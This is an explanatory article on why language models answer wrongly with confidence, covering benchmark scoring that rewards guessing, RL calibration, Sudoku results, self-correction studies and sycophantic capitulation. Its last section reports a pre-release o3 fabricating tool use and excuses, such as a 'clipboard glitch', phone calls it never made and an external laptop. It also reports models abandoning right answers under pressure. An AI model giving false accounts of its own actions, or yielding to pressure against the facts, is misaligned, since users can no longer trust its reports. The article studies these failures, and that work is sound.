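Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when its chances are poor. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth 0.

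| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 |

The guesser ranks higher despite its 27 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

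Partial credit still gives models an incentive to answer rather than admit they can't. If a test counts correctly filled cells, as *Temporal Self-Distillation* does, the four-column grid from the first section scores 56 per cent, while admitting failure scores nothing.

Reinforcement learning on final answers uses the same scoring during training. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If one guess in a group of ten is right, it scores 1, the other nine answers score 0, and the average is 0.1. Training then makes all nine less likely, whether they are wrong guesses or "I don't know." If all ten answers score 0, none is above average, so abstaining still gains nothing.

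This explains why a model answers at all, but it doesn't fully explain why the answer comes without a caveat. A grader that checks only the final grid gives the same mark whether or not the model adds that it is unsure. Similarly, if the reward depends only on correctness, the model gets the same reward for an answer whether it states 50 or 99 per cent confidence.

Even so, rewarding correctness alone seems to leave models overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of rewarding three small models trained to answer questions and state their confidence. The correctness-only reward tended to produce the most overconfidence, except for one model on one set of mathematics problems, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results. Pretrained models are often overconfident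 when asked to give their confidence as a number, and a reward that doesn't depend on that number creates no incentive to correct it.

The assured tone may come partly from written solutions in the training text, such as the answer pages of puzzle books, which don't usually include a warning that they may be wrong. Human raters may also contribute, because a rater who can't easily check an answer might prefer one that sounds sure. Post-training on such ratings would reward the tone directly. The incentive to guess doesn't depend on human raters, since it arises even when an automatic checker scores the answers.

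### How rewards sharpen probabilities

Post-training can also change the token probabilities themselves. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probability for an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the change, because the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams was 73.7 per cent before post-training with human feedback and 74.0 per cent after it, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. For instance, the LSAT score rose from 67 to 72 per cent, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent.

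*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of change. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) teach a model to imitate text, and the best imitation reproduces the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead favours whatever earns the most reward.

Suppose that on a certain kind of question the right answer is A 60 per cent of the time and B the rest, and nothing in the question shows which. Let p be the probability the model gives to A. Imitation training minimises

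−[0.6 · ln p + 0.4 · ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.6, so the trained model is calibrated. Reinforcement learning with one point per right answer maximises

0.6 · p + 0.4 · (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 · p

which is highest at p = 1. The rewarded model always answers A, with a token probability of 100 per cent, and is right 60 per cent of the time. The imitator, drawing its answers at random, is right only 52 per cent of the time. A small advantage for one answer has turned into near-certainty, and the model's accuracy has improved along the way. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise calls overconfidence a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness.

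To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues further trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data, each with a different method. One copy learned by imitation, one by GRPO, and one by DPO (direct preference optimization), which widens the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one. For tasks with fixed options, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

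| | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Imitation did best, but the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is stronger than these figures support. Both methods lowered the calibration error, which the researchers attributed to better accuracy, and only DPO reduced the AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that imitation can repair its calibration but doesn't show that reinforcement learning had damaged it. The before-and-after comparison of GPT-4 is more direct evidence of damage, but it covers only one model, from 2023.

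The sharpening is easy to see on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The starting model was between 10 and 90 per cent confident in only about 6 of every 100 answers. It was at least 90 per cent confident in 69, but only 54 of the 100 were right, so at least 15 were confident errors. After imitation training, the model's confidence was between 10 and 90 per cent for about 82 of every 100 answers.

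### Writing a Sudoku from left to right

A cell near the top of a Sudoku may depend on cells further down, as in the small puzzle from the first section. A model without a chain of thought has to make all the deductions for that cell within the limited computation that produces one token.

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to print solutions to 9×9 puzzles with no reasoning text. Each copy was trained on 1,000 puzzles of one kind and then made 32 attempts at each of 256 new ones.

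| Empty cells | Single attempts that were right | Puzzles with a right answer in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| 45 to 64 | 0% | 0% |

The researchers made the puzzles in the first four rows by removing digits at random from complete grids. The last row shows the original, very hard puzzles.

Unlucky draws cannot explain most of these failures. If every empty cell carried the same small risk of a slip, a model that gets 55.9 per cent of grids right with 16 empty cells should get about 31 per cent right with 32. It got only 8.7 per cent right, so the cells themselves must have become harder to fill. On 84 per cent of the puzzles with 32 empty cells, all 32 attempts were wrong. Wrong answers to those puzzles would fail the first section's rerun test for typos, because the model showed no sign of being able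 to produce the right grid.

Models have only recently become good at using a chain of thought to solve hard puzzles. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that none of the leading models it tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a single puzzle. The reasoning models followed strategies more systematically than the others but didn't revise wrong inferences. The researchers tried the reasoning models on only ten puzzles. In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* still found only isolated successes, by GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking at the easiest level.

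Davis and colleagues tested leading models twice on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles that require long chains of deduction. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, the researchers gave newer models 50 puzzles each, with reasoning effort set to high.

| | Solved | Ended without a grid | Grid broke a row, column or box rule | Average tokens per puzzle |
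|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 50 | 6 | 4 | 28,336 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 of 50 | 14 | 3 | 50,794 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 of 50 | 11 | 12 | 18,797 |

With 50 puzzles, each solving rate is uncertain by about 13 or 14 percentage points either way, so the gap between Astra and Opus could be chance. The comparison with April is also imprecise, because the researchers specify the reasoning effort only for October. But models can now solve some hard Sudokus. The same three models solved 96 to 100 per cent of smaller puzzles on a snowflake-shaped board, using only a few thousand tokens each. A current model with time to reason would probably solve most ordinary newspaper Sudokus, because they are much easier than the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

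Nearly half of the October failures ended without a grid, because the model ran out of tokens or the service returned an error. A user would notice those. The failures that matter here are the wrong grids. The prompt required the models to reply only with the completed grid, in digits, so they had no room to express doubt. At least 75 per cent of the grids that Astra and Opus returned were right, compared with 56 per cent for Sol, but the wrong grids came with no more sign of doubt than the right ones.

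These results measure reasoning in text. A model that can run code can more easily solve any ordinary 9×9 puzzle by writing a short program that tries digits and backtracks. It then only has to enter the puzzle correctly and copy the result.

Neural networks can also learn to withhold an answer. Davis and colleagues built one with 800,000 adjustable numbers, about a thousandth as many as the small Qwen model. It keeps a list of possible digits for every cell, removes candidates over repeated passes, and starts again when it detects a contradiction. Training penalised wrongly removing a candidate eight times as heavily as wrongly keeping one. The network solved 99.999 per cent of 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. In 1.27 million attempts, it gave four wrong answers and otherwise either solved the puzzle or abstained. It is a specialised solver, not a chatbot, and its search and training penalties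 probably both help it abstain instead of answering wrongly.

### Overconfidence that incentives don't explain

If scoring were the only cause of confident wrong answers, changing the scoring should eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues regard confident falsehoods as avoidable after pretraining. They point out that a system would never produce any if it answered only from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also says that these errors are not inevitable because models can abstain.

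Training experiments suggest that better rewards may not be enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines five reinforcement learning methods that take a model's stated confidence into account. One method, DCPO, left a calibration error of 29 points out of 100 on a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers first gave the model supervised training in stating calibrated confidence and then applied DCPO, the error fell to about 9 points. The paper attributes the high error to the narrow range of confidence that models state before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces, so if a model almost always says 95 per cent, there are few lower figures to reward.

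This finding is compatible with the incentive account, because earlier training that rewarded only correctness may have helped create the high starting confidence. It also means that a model can remain overconfident even if its developer corrects the scoring late in training.

The conversational format also affects a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented by the user. Scoring can't directly explain this difference, since the answer is equally right or wrong in both cases. A model may therefore be more confident in a wrong Sudoku grid because the conversation shows the grid as its own work.

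## Can a model tell that its own answer is wrong?

A model that apologises for a wrong Sudoku may have recognised its error, or it may merely be agreeing with the user's complaint. Recognition could involve several abilities that mere agreement does not require, and a model may have one without the others. Its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain a signal that the answer is wrong. It may use that signal to withhold or correct the answer before anyone complains. When a user does complain, it may give up wrong answers but keep right ones.

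### A signal that the answer is wrong

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence that models can judge their own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models answer trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, then showed each model one of its answers, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. Larger models judged their answers better, and seeing several of their other attempts at the same question helped. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so when it didn't. The models also tended to find their own answers plausible, which made the task harder than ordinary true-or-false questions.

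Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained on trivia could partly predict its success at arithmetic and code, but its predictions were poorly calibrated. To check whether such a model had only learned which questions are hard for everyone, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

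At temperature 0, a confidence based on token probabilities alone would always favour the answer already given, so a model can reject that answer only through a second evaluation, at least partly separate from the process that produced it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare producing an answer and evaluating it to recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

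In their main experiment, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions at temperature 0. Gemma answered each question and stated its confidence. In a separate prompt, they showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

The researchers looked for the signal at the line break directly after the answer. Gemma's activations at each token depend only on that token and the text before it, so at the line break the model has processed the question and the whole answer, but not the instruction to check it. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at this position, to predict whether Gemma would later endorse its answer.

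The signal at the line break differs from token probability. Token probability and stated confidence were about equally good at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. But among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (0.48), while stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74) and the probe predicted it very well (0.96). The activations therefore already contained most of the information about Gemma's verdict before the prompt asked for one.

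A probe that predicts a model's verdict on its own answer may still be poor at detecting errors, because the verdict is often wrong. Gemma endorsed 98 per cent of its right answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It rarely rejected an answer, but about five in six of those it rejected were wrong.

Gemma changed nearly all of the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of those it had endorsed, which raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Only about a third of the replacements were right, and nothing in Gemma's output indicated which. Its stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting successful repairs (0.52), and a probe at the line break did modestly better (0.61). The result was stronger in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77), and when Gemma judged wrong answers that the researchers had supplied (0.81 to 0.86). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that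 the activations encode both whether the model has made an error and whether it knows enough to fix it.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened in the network. They measured error detection with a score called d′, which is zero when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When they replaced the input representations of the answer's tokens with averages, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Then they restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring them at the line break, about halfway through the network, recovered 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring them at certain later positions recovered none of it, even though a probe could read the verdict there too.

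Overwriting the activations at the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At one of the middle layers, overwriting only that last token left d′ at 0.82, while overwriting both positions reduced it to 0.31. The line break is therefore only one of the routes by which the signal reaches the verdict. These interventions tested error detection, and the evidence on repair comes only from probes.

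The experiments used trivia and a sentence-classification task, without a chain of thought. Checking a Sudoku solution requires comparing digits across the whole grid, so a model that has an internal signal for wrong trivia answers may not have one for wrong Sudoku solutions.

### Do models act on their confidence?

A signal in the activations is useful only if it affects what the model does. Asking a model about its doubts is a poor test of this, because the model can imitate the many descriptions of doubt in its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead adapts tests from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by declining a difficult trial.

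In the Delegate Game, a model first sees the results of a practice round, which show how often a simulated teammate answers correctly. For each new question, it then chooses to answer or let the teammate answer, and the goal is to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it would get right and delegate the rest. Ackerman had asked the model all the questions beforehand to find out which ones it would get right.

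Many of the 17 models did this to some extent. The analysis used partial correlations, which remove the influence of visible cues such as a question's topic and length. The correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer it was never higher than 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The decisions correlated more strongly with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the answer options, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

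Models also relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a team score higher than both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. When Claude Opus 4.1 could write more than a single letter, it volunteered reasons for its choices. Ackerman found these reasons often contradictory, which suggests that they didn't describe what had determined its choices.

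A model can also have a useful signal about whether its answer is wrong but use the wrong threshold for deciding when to answer. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the games, found that GPT-4.1 answered too many questions itself and Grok 3 delegated too many.

The Second Chance Game is closer to the Sudoku exchange. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was incorrect and that it should choose a different one. To do so reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Some answers change anyway when the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said that the response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

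(change rate when told "incorrect" − change rate when told "lost") / (1 − change rate when told "lost")

The best models scored about 0.5, which is what a model would score if it changed 20 per cent of its answers in the control and 60 per cent in the game. A model could also raise its score by picking options it finds implausible or by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 had results that these strategies couldn't explain on both question sets. When GPT-4o changed an answer on the factual set, it chose its former second choice 73 per cent of the time. Picking at random from the three remaining options would give 33 per cent.

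When a user rejects a model's Sudoku solution, the old grid is still in the conversation. The model can therefore give a different grid by not copying the old one, without identifying any wrong digits.

### Correction without a complaint

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can find their own errors. The models answered questions, then reviewed their answers and tried again, without any information about whether the answers were right. For comparison, the researchers also used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct.

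| Accuracy | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing their answers made the models worse because they changed too many right ones. When an answer key was used to limit the review to wrong answers, reviewing could only help. A user who complains only about wrong Sudokus also tells the model which answers are wrong, so a correct second grid doesn't show that the model could have found the error on its own.

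Newer models do better, particularly where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Boolean satisfiability in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The task is to set variables to true or false so that a formula comes out true. Like a Sudoku, such a problem can be hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Having the models review their own answers removed 66 per cent of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, went from 76 to 94 per cent correct. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1 per cent of the problems.

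The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on another 9.3 per cent. Checking probably accounts for part of the difference between the tasks, but a second look also gives the model another attempt at the problem, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

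In these studies, a prompt asked the model to look again, but a chatbot that has just printed a Sudoku gets no such prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models would correct errors in their own output without being asked. Tsui planted the same error either in the model's reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. In a simple example, the planted error was the answer 3 to the question of what 1 + 1 makes. The model pointed out that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 was in its own reply.

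Because the error is identical, a model that corrects it for the user must have the knowledge to correct it in its own reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 per cent of errors in users' messages but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65 per cent. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41 per cent.

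Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average. Text usually stops after a finished answer, but "Wait" makes a correction a natural way to continue. However, every test item contained an error, so these figures can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12 per cent of the errors, or 87 per cent when "Wait" was added. With a chain of thought, it recovered from 84 per cent. Tsui attributes the reasoning models' advantage to their training data. In the ordinary training sets examined, at least half of the replies contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the median reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on text that includes corrections also reduces the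 blind spot.

The headline figure concerns planted errors, which may be easier for a model to recognise than its own. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest, whether in their own answers or in the user's message. The comparison also changes both where the error appears and whether the model gets a new turn in which to reply. A user's complaint about a Sudoku likewise gives the model a new turn, in which it can re-examine the grid. If it then finds the repeated digits, it may have been able to find them before the complaint.

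### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave 500 school mathematics problems to three older models and asked them to check their wrong solutions. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, corrected the smallest share of its errors.

| | Accuracy | Errors | Recognised as errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
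| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. An arithmetic slip disappears when the model recalculates, but a model that has misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand it again. Calculation errors made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22 per cent of DeepSeek's.

The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its lower rate could easily be chance. The models also classified their own errors, which assumes they could identify what had gone wrong. Stav and colleagues' results suggest that the task matters more than the strength of the model. On satisfiability problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest of the five models and repaired all of its few errors, while the weakest repaired half. On difficult open-ended reasoning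 questions, Gemini was again the most accurate but repaired the smallest share of its errors, about 9 per cent.

More usefully, Li found that a model that recognises more of its errors doesn't necessarily correct more of them. Claude 3 Haiku called only a tenth of its wrong solutions incorrect but fixed nearly three times as many, apparently just by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but fixed about a quarter. Its recognition rate may overstate this ability, because Li tested recognition only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100 per cent.

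### Giving way to a challenge

A simple way to challenge a model is to ask, "Are you sure?" *Certainty robustness* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes: the model may keep or abandon a right answer, or correct or repeat a wrong one. A count of changed answers doesn't separate corrections from abandoned right answers.

Models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers. On the logic questions described earlier, Pawitan and Holmes found that the original GPT-4 changed 83 per cent of its answers when told to think again carefully, while GPT-4o changed 18 per cent, although the two were similarly accurate. Newer versions weren't always steadier; for example, Mistral Large 2 changed its answers much more often than its predecessor.

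*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of user pressure on right and wrong answers separately. Under pressure, a Qwen model abandoned 42 per cent of its right answers and a Llama model 43 per cent. When their first answers were wrong, the same pressure led them to the right answer in only 12.5 and 14 per cent of cases, respectively. The second pair of figures doesn't show how often the models changed a wrong answer, because they could also replace it with another wrong one. In Qwen, asking "Are you sure?" was more effective than appealing to authority.

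These results limit what a user can learn from a model's admission of error. Suppose a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and a user challenges them all without knowing which are which. The upper row of the table uses GPT-4 Turbo's rates on the logic questions, where it changed 83 per cent of its right answers and 98 per cent of its wrong ones. The lower row uses Gemma's rates on the trivia questions, where it rejected 2 per cent of its right answers and 32 per cent of its wrong ones when asked whether they were correct.

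| | Concessions on 700 right answers | Concessions on 300 wrong answers | Share of concessions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's rates | 581 | 294 | 34% |
| Gemma 3's rates | 14 | 96 | 87% |

Before the challenge, each answer had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. At GPT-4 Turbo's rates, a concession raises that chance only to 34 per cent, because the model concedes almost as often when it is right. A refusal to concede would be far more informative, since about 95 per cent of the answers the model kept would be right. At Gemma's rates, a concession is strong evidence of an error, but the model doesn't concede two-thirds of its errors. The two sets of rates come from different questions and prompts, so the table doesn't show that Gemma is better at recognising its own errors.

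Current models still differ in how they respond to pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models with about 760,000 replayed conversations, each matched with a control that left out the user's objection. The models that gave way most to a plain challenge weren't generally those that gave way most when the user asserted the opposite answer. On questions with a true answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any work. Models were several times more likely to give way on questions where they were close to undecided, but they sometimes gave way even when they were certain.

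*Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with plausible arguments for wrong answers and found them more likely to give way on moral disputes and law than on mathematics. Models should also be less likely to give way on a Sudoku, because they can check the answer against the rules before replying. An apology without such a check is much weaker evidence that the model has recognized an error.

A model can present an answer confidently and still drop it at the first objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found two opposing biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them reluctant to change it. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them.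 When a model confidently gives a wrong grid and then apologizes as soon as someone objects, its behavior is consistent with both biases, and it may understand the puzzle no better than before.

### Finding an error without finding its cause

If a model detects that two 3s share a column, it has proof that the grid is wrong and some idea of where. But an unlucky draw, a miscopied row or a method that ignored columns could each have caused this error. To call it a typo, the model would have to identify which of these happened.

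The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found doesn't distinguish a slip from ignorance, as far as their experiments show. The model computes it only once the answer is complete, and it reflects how well that answer fits the question. A wrong answer could fit badly in either case.

Their finding about repairs gives more support to the typo claim. If a model's activations indicate that it can fix an error, then the right answer was in some sense available to it, as it is to a person who makes a typo. But neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict reflected this information, and there is no evidence that the word "typo" would.

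A model's explanation of an error also does not always match its usual performance. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found such mismatches when it compared explanations with the same model's accuracy and confidence in independent sessions.

Self-Correction Bench gives the clearest evidence that a model can find a mistake without knowing where it came from. The benchmark planted errors in replies presented as the model's own, and models corrected many of them when "Wait" was added. If a model had also explained such an error as its own typo, the correction would have been right but the explanation false, because the model had not made the error.

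## What excuses have researchers recorded?

A model's excuse is easiest to check when it describes something the model could not have done. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it a tool for running code, so any claim by o3 that it had run a program was false. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*.

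### The prime number and the clipboard

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a prime number, and o3 gave a number it claimed to have tested. When the user found that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a slip in typing it by hand and a "clipboard glitch". It said it had lost the real prime because it had closed the interpreter, the program in which it had supposedly run its code.

According to these explanations, o3 had still tested a prime, and the error occurred when the number was transferred to the chat window. The explanations don't fit together well, because someone who pastes a number from a clipboard doesn't type it by hand. Because the interpreter was closed, the one piece of evidence that could have supported the story was also unavailable.

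Arithmetic can't refute this excuse the way it could refute GPT-4's story about the unsquared term. Replacing one digit of a large prime with a different digit at random gives a multiple of 3 in 33 or 44 per cent of cases, depending on the prime and the digit replaced. A number that o3 had made up would be divisible by 3 about a third of the time. The user's discovery was therefore about as likely under either explanation, and we know the story was false only because o3 had no code tool. Many chatbots can run code, so a user who doesn't know which tools are switched on might well believe the story.

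Even if o3 had worked out a real prime in its chain of thought and then miscopied it, the clipboard and the interpreter would still be inventions.

The second conversation was about modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after a division. o3 gave 505690622, but the user had 408138267. o3 defended its number and blamed the user's software, much as GPT-4 had first suggested that Kohane's data might be at fault. It later said it had "fat-fingered" the input, meaning it had pressed a wrong key.

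The two numbers agree in only one of their nine digits, so a mistake in copying the result would not explain the difference. A typo in the input could explain it, because a small change there can alter every digit of the remainder. The same excuse could cover almost any wrong answer, since some mistyped input would probably produce it. A user could test the excuse by asking the model for the exact input it typed and repeating the calculation.

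### How often o3 did this

Transluce studied o3 in conversations with human users and with automated investigators, which are language models that play the user and look for a particular behaviour. Another language model graded the transcripts. The counts include 71 claims to have used an external laptop and 352 fabricated justifications. These counts come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter such claims.

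The researchers also compared o3 with two earlier OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which don't write a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than the two GPT models did. Transluce warned against treating this as a general ranking. The comparison covers only one kind of false claim, and a model that rarely makes it may make others.

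Users of the released o3 reported similar inventions. The blogger thezvi collected several in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. When one user was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made multiple phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another user asked for the sources of a statistic about scholarships and received a list that included private chats. A third found that o3 had made up details about an Airbnb host, which it admitted when he questioned it.

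Two readers' comments on the post describe excuses more like the typo excuse. One reader spent about 90 minutes following o3's instructions for using some software. Each time the reader couldn't find a menu or function, o3 apologised for thinking of an outdated version and described how the software "actually" worked. The task turned out to be impossible. As with the typo excuse, o3's apologies implied that it knew the right answer and had only recalled the wrong version, which kept the reader trying.

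After o3 stopped producing useful analysis of a coding problem, the other reader told it that it had been caught being bored. o3 replied that its focus had drifted and described an "autopilot bias". The reader suspected that the word "bored" had prompted this excuse, which would mean that the user supplied the theme and o3 filled in the details. Nobody checked these anecdotes against a log, but at least the phone calls could not have happened as described.

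### Six models explain their guesses

A later experiment found almost no excuses in which a model blamed something outside itself. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee gave six models three short exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. Lee used these answers because they were not what readers would expect from their writers. The 17-year-old's was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old's was casual and about season tickets for ice hockey.

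In 603 sessions, researchers then showed the model the correct matches and asked what had led to its choices. Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed something external, such as a misleading text. DeepSeek V4 gave three of them and GPT-5.6 Sol gave one.

That figure is hard to compare with the o3 counts for several reasons. Many of the 603 explanations came from models that had made no mistake. In the sessions that gave no information about where the texts came from, the models matched all three correctly 83 times out of 219. The task also involved no calculation or copying that a model could claim to have got wrong. Lee identified external blame by searching for set phrases, including some in which a model stood by its original reasoning. The search wasn't designed to find cases where a model blamed its own slip, such as mistyping a label.

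The models differed much more in how they criticised themselves. The table's accuracy and confidence figures come from the blind sessions, in which the texts had no introduction. The last column covers all the explanations.

| | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
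| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 did worse than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing, though the difference was barely statistically significant. It was the most confident model in these sessions and also the most self-critical. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and it used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68. In the passages Lee read, the word referred to DeepSeek's own reasoning.

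DeepSeek's diagnosis may well describe its errors correctly. In the blind sessions, it attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults 38 times out of 42, as it would if it relied on a stereotype about formal writing. But DeepSeek made the diagnosis after learning who had written what. Anyone who had matched the texts wrongly and then saw the answers could offer the same explanation without any access to the model's computation.

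GPT-4o made almost the same errors. Both models gave the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 25 of 42 blind sessions, and their overall accuracy and confidence differ by two percentage points. Yet only 2 of GPT-4o's 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping. Because the mistakes were so similar, the difference in explanations probably has more to do with how each model describes its mistakes than with what caused them.

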